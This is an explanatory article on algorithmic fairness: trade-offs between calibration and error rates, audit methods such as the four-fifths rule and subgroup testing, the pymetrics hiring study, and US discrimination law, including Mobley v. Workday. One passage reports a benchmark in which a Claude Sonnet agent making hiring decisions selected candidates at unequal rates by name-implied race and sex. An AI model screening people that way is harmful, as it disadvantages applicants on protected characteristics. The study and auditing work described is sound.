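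The agency can still choose which measure differs between the groups. Suppose it raises B's false positive rate to A's 30% and leaves the misses unchanged. It now flags 210 people in B by mistake instead of 90, along with the same 210 who warrant investigation, so precision in B falls from 70% to 50%. Equalizing the false positive rates this way subjects 120 more people in B to an unwarranted investigation and makes nobody in A better off.

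Alternatively, the agency could keep precision at 70% and lower A's false positive rate to B's 12.9%. The identity then requires a false negative rate of 70% in A, so the agency would find only 150 of the 500 people in A who warrant investigation, instead of 350. Chouldechova similarly finds that if COMPAS had the same precision and false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She suggests that accepting unequal precision may be preferable in some cases.

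Miconi notes that a model can equalise precision, the false negative rate and the ratio of flags to actual outcomes together. The invented tool does this, but its groups still differ in the false positive rate and in the share of unflagged people who have the outcome.

### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that applies before anyone sets a threshold. They start with three conditions: the score should be calibrated within each group, people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome should also have the same average score in both groups. The two averages replace the error rates.

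Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Calibration means that 20% of the people who score 0.2 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Adding up all the scores in a group therefore gives the number of people with the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. But a share p of the group averages x and the remaining 1 − p averages y, so

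p·x + (1 − p)·y = p.

For a given base rate p, this is the straight line y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Every such line passes through x = 1, y = 0, where everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, so the lines meet only at that point. Two such groups can therefore have the same x and y only if prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and all three conditions can hold, for instance when everyone's score is the base rate.

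Let x be the average score of people who warrant investigation and y the average score of people who do not. In group A, y = 1 − x, and in group B, y = 0.43 × (1 − x). If x is 0.80 in both groups, then y is 0.20 in A and 0.086 in B.

The proof holds whether a model or a person produced the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. As the permitted departures from the three conditions shrink towards zero, either the predictions must approach perfection or the base rates must approach equality. This does not establish how far from perfect prediction or equal base rates a tolerance of, for example, five percentage points would allow.

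Pleiss and colleagues studied calibrated scores that have to equalise only one of the two averages. Their method makes the score worse for the group with the smaller error by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because a random selection of people has the outcome about as often as the whole group.

To equalise the average scores of people who do not warrant investigation, the agency would have to raise B's average from 0.086 to A's 0.20. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.30 would raise it to 0.30, so the share of B that needs this treatment is

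(0.20 − 0.086)/(0.30 − 0.086) = 53%.

The agency would ignore the files of about half the people in B. The average score of people in B who do warrant investigation would fall from 0.80 to 0.53, which opens a new gap with A. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated score can meet the condition with less error if the score for A can't be improved. But they find the result unsatisfactory, because it only makes one group's predictions worse and leaves to chance whose information is used.

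Sometimes even this is impossible. If the average in A had been 0.40, no calibrated score for B could have matched it, because B's average cannot exceed 0.30. Pleiss and colleagues reached this limit with COMPAS when they tried to equalise the average scores of defendants who did not reoffend. On income data, they equalised one kind of error between men and women, but the gap in the other kind grew. Equalising did little harm only on a heart-disease dataset, where the groups' weighted errors were already nearly equal. They conclude it may be better in practice to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

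### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) reconcile the two criteria by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates in the decisions based on them. The theorem about average scores does not rule this out.

Suppose the agency accepts a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups. Then 70% of flagged people and 30% of unflagged people in A warrant investigation, compared with 50% and 15.5% in B. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated, and a single threshold of 40% for both groups reproduces the decisions. But if the agency wanted to investigate only people with a probability of at least 60%, it could not keep these error rates, because flagged people in B score only 50%. In general, a single threshold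 works only if, in each group, precision is at least as high as the threshold and the share of unflagged people with the outcome is below it.

Scores with only two values per group carry little information, so Reich and Vijaykumar's method searches for the most accurate scores that meet both conditions. It adjusts the scores separately for each group, and partly at random. In the example, the agency could use chance to reach the 30% false positive rate in B by picking 30% of B's cases at random and flagging 70% of those without looking at the files. Precision also remains unequal between the groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

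The method removed the racial gap in error rates on COMPAS at a threshold of 0.54 and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had failed on the same tool because they tried to equalise average scores, whereas this method equalises only the decisions.

Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender, using American survey data to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with higher education and 66.1% of those without it. With the adjusted scores, the lender approved 72.7% of creditworthy people in both groups and had slightly higher losses. This test equalised only one error rate, and the false positive rates still differed (29.9% and 33.9%). A model trained without sensitive features approved fewer creditworthy people in both groups (60.3% and 51.8%).

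### Demographic parity and equalized odds

A similar calculation covers the two criteria that organisations can most easily confuse with each other. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from the share of a group that a model selects, which is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Here TPR, the true positive rate, equals 1 − FNR. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

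difference in share selected = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

The difference in the share of each group flagged is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. A model with equal TPR and FPR flags people with the outcome no more often than people without it, so it predicts no better than chance. Kleinberg and colleagues had already noted this conflict, and the formula also gives its size. With false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both A and B, TPR exceeds FPR by 0.4. The base rates differ by 0.2, so the difference is 0.2 × 0.4, or eight percentage points. The agency would flag 50% of A and 42% of B.

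Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with a bank that preselects mortgage applications from invented applicants. Of the 6,000 applicants with long work experience, 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 young applicants. Each pair in the table gives the figure for experienced applicants first, then the figure for young ones.

| What the bank equalises | Share selected | True positive rate | False positive rate |
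|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Both error rates | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Share selected and true positive rate | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |

The conflict matters for Dutch practice. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing discrimination when organisations use profiling to choose people for closer checks. The framework compares each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, which Bargh and colleagues show is the same as demographic parity. This is often the only criterion available, because nobody knows the true outcomes of people who were not checked.

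Bargh and colleagues recommend examining the base rates before relying on demographic parity, because equal selection rates will produce unequal error rates if the base rates differ. That advice is sound only if the records show the true base rates. Groups C and D had different recorded fraud rates but the same true rate, so an organisation that trusted the records would see a conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates that did not exist.

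### How close a model can come

Few organisations need exact equality, so Bell and colleagues asked what becomes possible if precision and the two error rates may each differ slightly between groups. They divided the possible values into a grid and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. Allowing differences of up to ten percentage points raised the count from 3,640 under exact equality to 199,314. The counts depend on the grid, but even with a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Chouldechova had found the same pattern in COMPAS, where small differences in precision allowed a wide range of error rates.

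Suppose precision is 75% in invented group A and 65% in invented group B, and the tool misses 30% of cases in both. The false positive rates are then 23.3% and 16.2%. Allowing a ten-point gap in precision reduces the gap in false positive rates from 17.1 points to 7.2.

Getting every gap within five points takes either better predictions or fewer flags:

| | Precision, A and B | False negative rate, both groups | False positive rate, A and B |
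|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | 87.5%, 82.5% | 30% | 10.0%, 6.4% |
| Fewer flags | 72.5%, 67.5% | 75% | 9.5%, 5.2% |

Flagging fewer people meets the tolerance largely because the tool does so little. This may be acceptable for a fraud team that can investigate only a few cases, but in a tutoring programme it would leave three-quarters of the struggling pupils without help. A tolerance in percentage points is also lenient when rates are low. False positive rates of 1% and 4% pass a five-point test, although one group is wrongly flagged four times as often.

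Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American population survey. They ran an optimisation program to pick a list of people with a precision of at most 70% and nearly equal precision and error rates across groups. It found such lists, for at least some list lengths, in 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a group characteristic.

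Whether a list worked depended on more than the size of the base-rate gap. When the outcome was travel time and the groups were racial, base rates ranged from 48.5% to 69.2%, and lists covering between 5% and 55% of people worked. For a German exam in Ukraine, the gap was slightly smaller, with base rates of 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones, but no list length worked. Bell and colleagues found that lists were generally more likely to work when base rates were near 50%. Grouping people by both race and sex tends to make it harder to find a list that works, because the largest base-rate gap between these smaller groups is at least as large as the gap by race or sex alone.

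These results show what the arithmetic and the data permit, but nobody trained a model that achieved them. The program used everyone's actual outcome to pick the lists. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable list exists, some function selects it, even if that function only looks up each person's row number, which would make it useless for a new applicant. They leave open how to find a usable model, though they mention an algorithm by Hsu and colleagues that is meant to find one.

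With the invented tool, the agency can easily lower precision in B from 70% to 65% while missing the same number of people, because it only has to flag 23 more people by mistake. Raising precision in A from 70% to 75% is much harder, because the agency has to make 33 fewer mistaken flags while still finding the same 350 people. Raising the threshold will not normally achieve this, because the tool would also lose some of the 350. The agency needs information that better separates the people in A who warrant investigation from those who do not.

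In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) recommend keeping several conflicting criteria and setting a tolerance for each, because dropping a criterion also drops the interests it represents. Someone must still decide how to divide the remaining inequality among people wrongly flagged, people missed and the users of the score.

Developers who don't choose a fairness criterion will usually end up near calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, a model with low prediction error is often calibrated across groups without special effort. If base rates differ between groups, average scores among people without the outcome will then differ too, much as they did with COMPAS. Pleiss and colleagues thought it would help COMPAS most to gather more data or more informative features for Black defendants, because better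 predictions for the group with the larger errors would narrow the gap without making anyone else's predictions worse.

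## Measuring the gap between groups

Once an organisation has chosen a fairness criterion, an auditor can measure how far its model departs from it. The audit usually has five steps:

1. Find out which group each person belongs to.
2. Choose the unit of analysis, such as one job, one employer or everyone the model has scored.
3. Compute the relevant rate for each group and compare the rates.
4. Test whether chance could explain the difference.
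5. Repeat the comparison for smaller subgroups, such as older Black women.

Calculating the gap between groups is simple, but whether a gap appears can depend on the choice of unit. Many organisations also have no record of people's race.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known measure comes from guidelines that American employment agencies issued in 1978. The impact ratio is each group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. According to the text reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), the agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a substantially lower selection rate. In the invented example, 50% of group A and 70% of group B pass unflagged, so the impact ratio is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 and the tool falls below the four-fifths threshold.

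The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. However, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026, cited by the federal personnel office OPM, concluded that the guidelines are unlawful, and National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a plan by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to rescind them.

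The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool flags 5% of one group and 2% of another for investigation, the pass rates are 95% and 98%, and the impact ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity. Yet people in the first group are 2.5 times as likely to be flagged. When most people get the favourable outcome, an auditor should also compare the rates of the unfavourable one, as DWP did for its benefit advances.

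### Whether chance could explain the gap

The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, so auditors usually add a significance test. The pooled z-test starts by assuming that the model selects both groups at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is the selection rate of the two groups combined:

p̂ = (s_A × n_A + s_B × n_B)/(n_A + n_B),

where s is a group's selection rate and n is its number of people. The test then divides the observed difference by the typical size of a difference due to chance:

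z = (s_B − s_A)/√(p̂ × (1 − p̂) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)).

If the underlying rates are equal, z falls outside the range from -1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and by convention the auditor calls the gap significant when z is outside that range. The first two rows below use the invented tool, and the third uses a much larger sample with a much smaller gap.

| People in each group | Pass rates, A and B | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
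|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50%, 70% | 0.71 | 1.58 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 50%, 70% | 0.71 | 2.89 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 58%, 60% | 0.97 | 2.88 | No | Yes |

The result in the first row is not evidence that the tool treats the groups alike. If the true pass rates were 50% and 70%, a test on 30 people per group would miss the gap about two times in three.

In small samples, the four-fifths rule can flag a gap that arose by chance. If both groups have a true pass rate of 60%, two samples of 30 will produce an impact ratio below 0.8 about 28% of the time. With 100 people per group, this happens about 5% of the time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language models acting as agents, found a ratio below 0.8 in one of its 34 comparisons. A Claude Sonnet model making hiring decisions selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black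 women, a ratio of 0.774. A separate randomisation test also found a difference, but the comparison used only 24 invented profiles, so the result should be read cautiously.

With thousands of applicants, even minor differences between groups become statistically significant, so *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the impact ratio instead. Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z avoids many false alarms, but it does not help detect real gaps in small samples.

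The same z-test works for error rates, but it uses fewer people. A comparison of false positive rates includes only people who lack the outcome, here 500 of the 1,000 in group A and 700 of the 1,000 in group B. Any mistakes in the labels also affect the measured rates.

### Pooled audits and audits of single positions

A vendor's software may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out in the total. Invented numbers show how completely they can cancel:

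| | Group A pass | Group B pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, against B |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, against A |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose 70% of applicants from each group pass for the warehouse job and 40% from each group pass for the finance job. If 80 of 100 people in A and 20 of 100 in B apply for the finance job, and the rest apply for the warehouse job, the pooled pass rates are 46% for A and 64% for B. The impact ratio is then 0.72.

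### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The company recommends everyone who scores 0.5 or more, and employers probably reject most of the others without reading their applications. The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

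When applications for all positions were pooled, every group passed the four-fifths rule. The gap of 5.8 percentage points between Black and White applicants is far too large to be chance, given more than 150,000 applications from Black applicants, but the impact ratio is 0.90, above the rule's 0.8 threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers reached the same result. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misapplies the rule, because the agencies designed it to find discrimination by a single employer and apply it job by job. They therefore tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

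| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
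| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Even grouping positions by occupation hid these gaps in nearly every occupation. The combined impact ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

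The correction in the table deals with the number of tests. A 5% test on 772 positions would produce about 39 significant gaps even if none of them was real. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ranked k ≤ (k/772) × 0.05.

That gap and all those ranked above it count as significant. For example, the 100th smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0065. On average, at most 5% of the gaps the method accepts are then due to chance. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how common adverse impact was, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected one may matter just as much in enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single suspicious position.

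Nearly 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so the 10.6% is a share of those 772 positions, not of all 1,746. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race or affected positions with too little data. That argument is sound for the total, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who reported their race, or the positions they applied to, differed from the rest.

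The results are notable because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. An earlier outside study, funded by the company, examined seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they cannot explain the failures. One possible explanation is that a model can pass on the vendor's test data and then be used on a different mix of applicants. Their study also did not measure how well applicants would have done the job, and it covers only one vendor's games, so it is weak evidence about software that reads CVs.

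Testing each position separately can still miss a pattern across employers. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics-screened positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than independent decisions with the same rejection rates would have produced. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms. In that experiment, repeated rejections matched the prediction for independent decisions. The comparison is suggestive, but Kline and colleagues made their applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which would produce some repeated rejections under any screening method.

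### Why subgroups multiply faster than data

A model can treat each race alike and each sex alike while singling out one combination of the two. Suppose a tool has these false positive rates, with equal numbers of innocent people in each cell:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Group B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Both groups | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An audit by group alone or by sex alone would find no gap, although men in group A face four times the risk of women in group A. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to produce a desired result.

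An audit that checks every combination of attributes soon has too few people in each to measure reliably. Five racial categories, two sexes, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations. Including broader groups, such as disabled women of any race and age, brings the total to 269. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations and halves the average number of people in each. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications, or 30 per combination, and only about 12 if 40% of applicants report the necessary information. A pass rate of 60% measured on 12 people has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. If an auditor ran 80 independent tests at the 5% level without a correction, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%.

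When Bommasani and colleagues split the racial groups by sex, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Both figures are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. Splitting applicants into more and smaller groups is likely to raise that highest rate, partly by chance.

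Chance also affects which subgroup appears to fare worst. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran repeated audits on American census survey data, leaving out any cell with fewer than 25 people. When two runs of the same uncorrected method differed only in their random seed, and therefore in the people sampled, the worst-off combination of race and sex differed in 58.4% of comparisons. In 55.0% of the cases where one run appeared to narrow a gap by race or sex, it also appeared to make things worse for combinations of the two. An auditor who reports a worst-off subgroup should therefore repeat the audit and report how often the same subgroup comes last.

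### What an audit of many subgroups can guarantee

Researchers have proposed two main criteria for large collections of overlapping subgroups. Subgroup fairness, as *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) defines it, limits the gap in false positive rates after weighting it by size. For every subgroup g in the collection,

α(g) × |FPR(g) − FPR| ≤ γ,

where α(g) is the share of the population who belong to g and lack the outcome, FPR is the rate for everyone, and γ is the tolerance. The weighting keeps small, noisy subgroups from dominating the audit, but it also protects them less. Suppose the members of a subgroup who lack the outcome make up 1% of the population, and their false positive rate is 40 points above average. The subgroup then contributes 0.004, exactly as much as one where such members make up 20% of the population and the gap is two points.

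Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires a score to be calibrated within every subgroup in the collection. In the form given by *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), the condition for each subgroup G and score v is

|share of people in G scoring v who have the outcome − v| ≤ γ.

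With a tolerance of 0.05, between 25% and 35% of the disabled women over 50 who score 0.30 must have the outcome, and the same must hold for every other subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this requirement is compatible with accurate prediction, which isn't always true of equal error rates. As with ordinary calibration, error rates generally still differ between subgroups with different base rates.

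Multicalibration protects only groups in a collection chosen in advance, which *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes as large, identifiable subgroups. It guarantees nothing for groups that are below the minimum size or that the recorded features cannot identify. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the amount of data needed to learn a multicalibrated score grows with 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

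Computation is a further obstacle when the collection is too large to list, for instance when it contains every group that some formula over dozens of features can define. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that even checking a classifier's false positive rates on a given dataset is then computationally hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* finds that measuring the multicalibration error of an existing score can be harder than learning a new score that meets the criterion. With a list of 269 subgroups, a computer can check each one, and the limit is the shortage of data. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* handles the many comparisons by computing confidence intervals that all hold at once with a chosen probability, which makes them wider than separate intervals would be.

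### When group membership is missing

Organisations often lack the group data that an audit needs, and American lenders generally may not collect applicants' race outside mortgage lending. Auditors then infer it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe in detail. It takes the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race and updates it with the person's address:

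P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. Someone with that surname who lives there has a two-in-three probability of being Black. This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which fails when relatives live near one another.

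Mistakes in the inferred groups mix their results together. Imagine that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with true pass rates of 50% and 70%, and that the inferred group is right 80% of the time. If the misclassified people are typical of their own group, the measured pass rates will be

A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%,

B: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the impact ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.82, so a tool that had failed the four-fifths rule would now pass.

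Misclassified people are often not typical, though, because address is related to income as well as race. Suppose the auditor infers group membership from address alone, assigning everyone in one poor district to A and everyone else to B:

| | Lives in the district | Lives elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, passes | 360 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Group B, passes | 100 of 200 | 600 of 800 | 700 of 1,000 |
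| Everyone, passes | 460 of 1,000 | 740 of 1,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 |

The inferred group is again right for 80% of people, but the auditor now measures pass rates of 46% and 74%, a gap of 28 points. The auditor could instead count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities, so that each resident of the district counts as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B. This gives pass rates of 51.6% and 68.4%, and the gap of 16.8 points is too small. Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, found the same pattern in mortgage data. Assigning each person to one group generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the probability required for assignment, while counting people partly in both groups tended to understate it.

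Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums to compare inferred with self-reported race. They found that using inferred race could shrink or enlarge the estimated differences between racial groups, even when overall accuracy was high.

A more defensible approach is to report every gap consistent with the data, as *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proposes. In the example, the auditor knows how many people pass in each area and what share of each area belongs to A, but not which individuals belong to A. Between 260 and 460 of the 800 A members in the district could have passed, and between none and all of the 200 elsewhere. Group A's pass rate could therefore be anywhere from 26%, with B's at 94%, to 66%, with B's at 54%. A could trail B by as much as 68 percentage points or lead by as much as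 12. To narrow that range, the auditor needs a proxy that separates the groups better, further assumptions about who passed, or people's own answers about their race.

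## What discrimination law requires and forbids

Discrimination law can require an organisation to reduce a gap between groups, but it also restricts how. Most methods need the protected attribute at some point, whether to measure the gap, to train a corrected model or to make decisions about individuals. American and European Union law are both strictest about using it in decisions about individuals.

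| Use of the attribute | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a gap | Generally lawful, though most lenders may not ask applicants their race | Easier for sex and age than for ethnicity, religion or health, which data protection law restricts |
| Training a model that does not see the attribute when it scores people | Unsettled | Probably lawful if the organisation may hold the data |
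| Deciding about a person | Mostly unlawful, with an explicit ban for employment tests | Mostly unlawful, with narrow exceptions |

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main American law on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even without hostility. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires only that the attribute was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also mattered. An employer whose screening model takes race as an input therefore risks liability even if race barely changes the score.

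Disparate impact applies to rules that are neutral on their face. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs at its generating plant. As the summary on Justia explains, the company did not intend these requirements to measure the ability to learn a particular job. They excluded Black workers disproportionately, and the Court ruled against the company although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

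1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

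A low impact ratio therefore helps the applicant with the first step but does not by itself make a model unlawful. The applicant normally has to identify the specific practice responsible, which could be difficult with a model that combines hundreds of features. But the statute allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The third step makes the search for less discriminatory models legally relevant.

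The Constitution offers less protection. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), an unintentional racial gap in government decisions does not by itself violate equal protection. A defendant who challenges a court's risk score on that ground has to show a discriminatory purpose.

### Federal policy since 2025

Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). According to a passage of the order that the Justice Department quoted, the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The order did not change Title VII, because a president cannot repeal a statute.

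On 9 June 2026 the department's legal advisers went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's interpretation of the law is unconstitutional, and would make each step of a claim harder for applicants:

- From the start of the lawsuit, applicants would have to put forward facts showing that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
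- The employer would only need to show that the practice was a reasonable or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would be presumed job-related.
- The applicant's alternative would have to be equally effective, taking cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

On this reading, a screening model that predicts job performance only slightly better than chance could probably pass the second step. Meeting the 1978 guidelines takes much more, typically a validation study showing that the score is related to important parts of the job.

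The opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes. It does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In practice it affects enforcement, and CBS News expects employees who complain to the EEOC to find it harder to win. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that on 30 June the commission withdrew two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old. It has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

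Credit rules have changed more directly. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and from 1977 its text stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", according to NCLC, a consumer law group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. Under the new text, the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate impact enforcement in August.

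It is unclear whether courts will accept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders still cannot legally treat applicants differently because of race or sex.

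### State law and Mobley v. Workday

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal agencies do. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They make an employer's bias testing, or failure to test, relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but legislators postponed its planned February 2026 start.

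The Massachusetts attorney general has applied disparate impact to a lending model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the attorney general's allegations about its underwriting. One of the model's features was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The case settled, so no court ruled on the model.

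The most closely watched American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley filed it in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday argued that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 the judge ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates screening to it. She allowed the disparate impact claims to continue and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims.

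In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, covering applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had not recommended since September 2020. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, which the judge called "odd" for a company based in the state (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

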